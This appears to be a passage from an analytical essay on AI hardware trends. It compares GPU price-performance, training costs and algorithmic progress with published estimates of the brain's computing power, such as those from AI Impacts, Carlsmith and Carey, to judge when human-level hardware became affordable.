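At single precision (32 bits), the GB300 is about 17 times more expensive per GFLOPS than the cheapest GPUs of 2017, before adjusting for inflation. AI Impacts took the 2017 prices from lists of mostly consumer graphics cards, whereas Nvidia built the GB300 for data centres and devoted little of its hardware to single precision, which has become a lower priority, as double precision did earlier. At 8 bits, a common choice for AI work, the GB300 is about 3.5 times cheaper per GFLOPS than the 2017 cards were at 32 bits, and at 4 bits it is about ten times cheaper.

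It is fairer to compare data-centre chips with one another. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300 offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, or a tenfold gain about every six years. The size of the gain still depends on using the lowest precision. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300 offers 2.3 times the performance per dollar of the earlier H100, which is consistent with using the GB300's 4-bit speed. At 8 bits, the advantage is only about 1.5 times.

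Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) still charts 32-bit speed, with a warning that AI training usually runs faster at lower precision. The gap between 32-bit and lower-precision speed keeps widening. By Nvidia's specifications, its newest chip, Rubin, has about 1.6 times the GB300's 32-bit speed but 3.5 times its 8-bit speed.

Prices also reflect what sellers can charge. Epoch AI estimates that the B200, a close relative of the GB300, costs about $6,400 to make, and Nvidia's chief executive said the chip would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. Google gets about two and a half times the GB300's performance per dollar from one of its own chips, partly because it pays close to the production cost. Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026) reported price increases on systems that ship from early 2027, and Morganbesser's *Nvidia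 says it’s raising some prices more than 15%* (2026) linked them to soaring memory costs. A 15% increase would cut the GB300's 8-bit performance per dollar from 116 to about 101 GFLOPS.

### Spending and better algorithms

Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the growth in computing for AI. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020, and that the cost of training grows by a factor of 3.5 a year. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49, the yearly improvement in chips' value for money, gives 5.2, which roughly matches the growth in computing, although the figures cover different periods. On a logarithmic scale, better value for money accounts for about a quarter of the growth and extra spending for the rest. At these rates, spending rises tenfold in less than two years, while chips take nearly six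 years to become ten times better value.

Spending has grown faster than earlier estimates implied. In *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of the largest training runs was growing by a factor of about 1.6 a year, and expected growth to stay slow. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues found that costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. They estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, counting energy and the value the hardware lost during training, and that the hardware would have cost $800 million to buy. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

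Hardware trends also leave out improvements in software. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and late 2025. For the best-value models, the price fell by a factor of five to ten each year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at models that anyone can download and run, because competition keeps their prices close to cost. They then divided the fall in those models' prices by the fall in hardware prices. Algorithms accounted for a factor of about three a year, twice the 1.49 that Epoch AI measured for chips.

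The rate varied widely with the level of performance. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the price of the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The total cost of running the tests stayed flat or rose, because developers kept releasing larger models that reason for longer before answering.

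## How much hardware matches a brain, and when is it affordable?

We can use the falling price of computing to predict when human-level AI will arrive only if we know how much computing it needs. Grace's *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* (2015) takes other people's estimates of how much computing the brain does and calculates what matching hardware would cost under each.

Grace considered two extreme cases. If the brain uses simple algorithms, something like human-level AI could appear as soon as somebody has enough hardware and puts a little work into the software. If the brain depends on methods nobody understands, no realistic amount of hardware would make up for that lack of understanding. Most possibilities lie in between, so she thought the point when hardware matches the brain was "a disproportionately likely time" for human-level AI to arrive.

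| Estimate | FLOPS | Price per hour in 2015 | Reaches $100 an hour (tenfold fall every 4 years) | Reaches $100 an hour (tenfold fall every 12 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10¹³ | $3 | already passed | already passed |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | 2027 | 2051 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical detail | 10²² | $1 billion | 2043 | 2099 |
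| Sandberg and Bostrom, chemical detail | 10²⁵ | $1 trillion | 2055 | 2135 |

Grace used the four-year trend. The last column repeats her calculation at roughly the slower rate that AI Impacts found in 2017. Much of the spread in the estimates arises because the researchers estimated different things. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the hardware needed to simulate a brain at three levels of detail, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the hardware needed to do the same job as a brain.

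Moravec didn't expect suitable computers until the 2020s, but Grace found that they were already cheap enough by his own figures. He was waiting for the price to fall to $1,000, while she thought somebody would build one at $1 million. She estimated that a $1,000 "brain" working 40-hour weeks for a few years would cost 16 cents an hour, far less than the value of its work.

### Measuring communication instead of arithmetic

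A month later AI Impacts published its own estimate, which Grace summarised in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015). The estimate uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), which measures how fast a computer moves information around. Graph500 ranks supercomputers by TEPS. Each computer builds a huge random network of points and links, picks a starting point, and follows links outwards until it has searched the network. Its score is the number of links it follows per second.

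AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) gives several reasons to think communication may limit a brain more than arithmetic does. As a computer grows, the connections it needs multiply faster than its processors, and the brain is a very large computer. By AI Impacts' estimate, the brain also uses at least a tenth of its energy on communication, which evolution would probably have cut if it were of little use. Communication is also easier to measure, because researchers can count the electrical spikes that neurons use to communicate over long distances, but nobody knows what should count as one "operation" in a brain.

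The brain has about 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each neuron fires about 0.1 to 2 times a second. Multiplying these ranges gives 18 to 640 trillion spikes crossing synapses each second. If each crossing counts as one traversed edge, the brain performs 18 to 640 trillion traversed edges per second (TEPS). The best supercomputer of the time, Sequoia, reached 23 trillion.

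AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* spreads a supercomputer's purchase price over five years and adds energy costs, which gives $0.26 an hour per billion TEPS. At that rate, hardware matching a brain cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. Storage cost less than ten cents an hour. AI Impacts guessed that TEPS prices fell tenfold every four years, like FLOPS prices, and forecast that the hardware would cost less than $100 an hour in seven to fourteen years, between 2022 and 2029, though its figures give 6.7 to 12.9 years.

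The assumption that one spike equals one traversed edge could be wrong if the exact timing of spikes carries extra information, though one of the researchers expected this to change the estimate by less than a factor of two. AI Impacts also had no good data on how often synapses transmit, so it used the firing rate of neurons. If neurons that fire often have more synapses, the true figure is higher. The estimate also leaves out signals inside neurons. Finally, Graph500's network has about 32 links per point, while the brain has 3,600 to 6,400 per neuron. AI Impacts expected this to make little difference, because search time depends mainly on the total number of links.

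AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* converts this estimate to FLOPS so that it can be compared with the others. It uses the median ratio from eight supercomputers, 1.9 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOPS. At that ratio, the brain performs about 1 × 10¹⁶ to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS, or about 530 floating-point operations for each spike that crosses a synapse. AI Impacts had not investigated whether the ratio is similar in brains.

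That ratio also varies between computers. RIKEN's *Fugaku Tops Graph500 Ranking* (2025) reports that Japan's Fugaku supercomputer reached about 204 trillion TEPS. *スパコンランキングの結果概要* (2026), a summary of supercomputer rankings by Japan's science ministry, MEXT, lists it at 442,000 trillion FLOPS. Fugaku's ratio is therefore about 0.46 billion TEPS per trillion FLOPS, which would make the brain estimate four times higher.

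### The 2017 formula

In December 2017 AI Impacts put its brain estimate and its new price data together. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) asks when we will have human-level hardware, meaning hardware that does as many computations per second as a brain at no more than the cost of a human worker. The formula is:

T = log_R(H/C)

C is the FLOPS a dollar buys today, H is the FLOPS a dollar must buy to compete with a human, and R is the factor by which FLOPS per dollar grow each year. H/C is the factor by which FLOPS per dollar must still grow, and the logarithm converts it into T, the number of years that growth will take.

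AI Impacts derived H from a human wage of "very roughly" $100 an hour. A computer that runs day and night for three years works 26,280 hours, so at that wage a buyer could spend $2.6 million on it. Dividing the brain's 1 to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS by $2.6 million gives an H of 4 to 130 GFLOPS per dollar. This leaves out electricity and assumes the computer is never idle. The wage is also generous. At $25 an hour, H would be four times higher, which would add a little over two years to T at the fastest growth rate and about nine at the slowest.

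For C, AI Impacts used 0.3 to 30 × 10⁹ FLOPS per dollar. R ranged from 1.16, which gives a tenfold improvement about every 16 years, to 1.78, which gives one every four years. The published answer was −14 to 41 years, where a negative number means the date has passed. Both ends of that range use the slow rate, as the first row shows.

| R | Years per factor of ten | Lowest H, highest C | Highest H, lowest C |
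|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | about 16 | −14 years | 41 years |
| 1.26 | 10 | −9 years | 26 years |
| 1.78 | 4 | −3.5 years | 10.5 years |

At the fast rate, the whole range runs from mid-2014 to mid-2028. The slow rate is especially hard to defend for the −14 figure, which counts backwards and so depends on how fast prices fell before 2017. AI Impacts itself thought they had fallen much faster than the slow rate for much of that time.

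AI Impacts also replaced the end points with full probability distributions. This gave a range of −14 to 22 years with its own brain estimate and −31 to 99 years with a much wider set of estimates. It weighted the first at 60% and the second at 40%. It then estimated a 30% chance that human-level hardware already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040, and a 25% chance that it would come later, though it was not confident in these odds.

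The conversion from TEPS to FLOPS made brain-equivalent hardware look much cheaper. Hardware matching the low brain estimate cost $4,700 an hour when AI Impacts priced it in TEPS in 2015. When the same estimate is converted to FLOPS and priced with the 2017 figures, the hardware costs between $13 and $1,300 an hour. AI Impacts took its conversion ratio from supercomputers, but the cheapest FLOPS in its price range came from GPUs, which cost about a hundredth as much per FLOPS. If communication is the bottleneck, using these cheaper FLOPS doesn't remove it.

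### The comparison in 2026

The table below shows what it would cost to match the brain estimates with Nvidia's GB300. It spreads the $43,000 price over three years and assumes the chip always runs at its peak speed.

| Precision | Hourly cost of the low brain estimate (10¹⁶ FLOPS) | Hourly cost of the high brain estimate (34 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | $197 | $6,700 |
| 16-bit | $6.50 | $223 |
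| 8-bit | $3.30 | $111 |
| 4-bit | $1.10 | $37 |

At 8 bits, a dollar buys 116 GFLOPS, just short of the 130 that the high estimate requires. At 16 bits it buys 58, which is enough for most of the estimated range. So by AI Impacts' standard, human-level hardware has probably arrived for low-precision work. At 32 bits it hasn't, even by the low estimate. Nobody knows what precision a brain needs, but the supercomputer speeds behind the brain estimate were probably measured at 64 bits, so the 8-bit comparison probably overstates how close the chip comes to matching a brain.

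The 2015 forecast about TEPS has done worse. Nvidia set the Graph500 record in November 2025, with 410 trillion TEPS on 8,192 of its H100 GPUs in a commercial data centre. That was twice Fugaku's score, and MEXT lists the same system in first place in June 2026. Nvidia's score is still below the high brain estimate of 640 trillion TEPS.

Each H100 contributed about 50 billion TEPS, so matching a brain would take about 360 of them on the low estimate and about 12,800 on the high one. To meet the target of $100 an hour, an H100 would have to rent for 28 cents an hour on the low estimate and less than a cent on the high one. If we assume a round figure of $2 an hour for rental, a brain's worth of TEPS costs $720 to $26,000 an hour. On the low estimate, the cost should have fallen to $100 by about 2022, but it is still about seven times that. On the high estimate, the cost is due to reach $100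 in two or three years, which would require prices to fall by a factor of more than 250.

On the same assumption, TEPS have become 6.5 times cheaper in ten and a half years, or about ten times cheaper every 13 years. If the rental price were $1, a tenfold drop would take nine years, and if it were $3, 16 or 17 years. All of these rates are much slower than the tenfold drop every four years that AI Impacts guessed, and close to the slower rate it later measured for FLOPS. The true improvement is probably somewhat faster, because the rental price includes the owner's profit and the 2015 figure did not.

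Newer chips may do better than the H100, and small networks take far less hardware to search. Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025) lists a single machine that reaches 1.8 trillion TEPS on 83 watts, as fast as 37 of the H100s in the record run. But its network has only about a billion links, while the brain has at least 180 trillion synapses. The record run's network had 35 trillion links, also fewer than the brain, so a network with as many links as the brain might be harder to search.

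### Carlsmith's estimate

AI Impacts' brain estimate may also be too high. Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), the fullest review of the question. He thought 10¹⁵ FLOPS was more likely than not enough to do any mental task a brain can do, given the right software, and saw less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOPS would be needed.

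The method Carlsmith trusted most starts from almost the same numbers as AI Impacts' estimate. His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), multiplies 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes a second to get 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses each second. He allowed 1 to 100 operations for each, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPS. He thought this range would plausibly also cover learning and the computation that determines whether each neuron fires. AI Impacts' figure is higher mostly because its conversion implies 530 operations per spike, while Carlsmith allowed at most 100.

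He checked the range in other ways. Scaling up from image-recognition software to the whole brain gave 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS, though he called some of the inputs "very made-up". Estimates based on models of the retina went as high as 10²⁰ FLOPS. The physical limit on the energy needed to erase information suggests that a brain running on 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOPS, but only if its operations resemble a computer's. He mentioned AI Impacts' TEPS method as promising but had not vetted it.

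Carlsmith also doubted that "equivalent to a brain" has one clear meaning. He compared it to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. Some number of bricks would be enough to build a bridge over the same river, but that number is not a measure of the steel or the minimum number of bricks needed. He warned that his experts were not a representative sample, and that his way of finding them may have favoured people who lean towards low estimates.

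If 10¹⁵ FLOPS is enough to match a brain, the hardware was already cheap when Carlsmith wrote. He priced a V100, an older Nvidia GPU, at about $10,000 for 10¹⁴ FLOPS. Ten V100s would therefore provide 10¹⁵ FLOPS for less than $4 an hour, with their price spread over three years. Carlsmith stressed that this did not mean human-level AI was near, because a computer also needs enough memory, fast enough communication and, above all, the right software.

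### Training and software

Most modern AI software is produced by training, which takes far more computing than running the finished system. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an image classifier uses about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture, but training it took a billion times as many. Forecasts based on the price of running hardware that matches one brain for an hour don't include the cost of training.

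In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for AI Impacts, Carey (2018) used the organization's figures for brain computing and computing prices to ask when training would become large enough for an AI that learns as efficiently as a person and needs a brain's worth of computing for 18 years. The median brain estimate AI Impacts had collected was 10¹⁸ FLOPS. Running at that speed for 18 years comes to about 7 million petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations a second. The largest experiment at the time, the Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero, had used 1,860 petaflop/s-days.

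The computing used in the largest experiments was then doubling every 3.5 months, a pace that would take it to 7 million petaflop/s-days within three and a half years. But the cost was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey calculated that, starting from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, a private company would reach a $20 billion spending limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years, and the US government a $200 billion limit in five or six. The growth he extrapolated has since slowed to about fivefold a year.

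Carey worried that AI learns more slowly than people. A person would need about 300 years to play as many games of Go as AlphaGo Zero played to become superhuman, so he added a second milestone, the amount of computing a brain does in 300 years. A third milestone, simulating the evolution of the brain, was still decades away.

We can estimate the cost of the first two milestones using GB300 GPUs. At 8 bits, 200 of them supply 10¹⁸ FLOPS. Since each GPU lasts three years, 18 years of that computing would take 1,200 GPUs and cost about $52 million, and 300 years would cost about $860 million. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed, so both figures could easily double or triple, but leading AI companies can afford either. If we accept the training objection, the date when hardware is sufficient is later, but on the median brain estimate that date has also passed.

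*On AI and Compute*, a 2019 reply to Carey, argues that most of his brain figures estimate the computing needed to simulate a brain in physical detail, but that the relevant quantity is how much useful computing a brain does. With estimates nearer Kurzweil's 10¹⁶, enough hardware would arrive sooner, and researchers would then be waiting for better algorithms. The post also compares the computing power of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, to that of a blackbird. One commenter found the blackbird vastly more impressive because it copes with the real world and has only one life to learn how, and if that is right, the bird's advantage lies in its software.

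Grace had anticipated this objection in 2015. She wrote that if we knew we had "uneventfully passed human-level hardware", we could rule out the idea that hardware is overwhelmingly important and begin to doubt that it is even fairly important. We might then expect human-level AI later. In 2017, AI Impacts thought human-level hardware might already exist, and applied this argument. It took the lack of human-level AI as some evidence against the idea that hardware matters most, but still thought that its hardware estimates, on the whole, made an early arrival more likely.

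The argument depends on knowing where the threshold lies. On Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵, the 18 years of computing in Carey's first milestone would have cost about $600,000 in V100s in 2020, including training. Nobody built human-level AI for that price, so if this estimate is right, we lacked software that learns as efficiently as a brain. On Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10²², matching a brain would still take two million GB300s running at 8 bits and cost over $3 million an hour, and nobody has yet tested whether that much computing would produce human-level AI.
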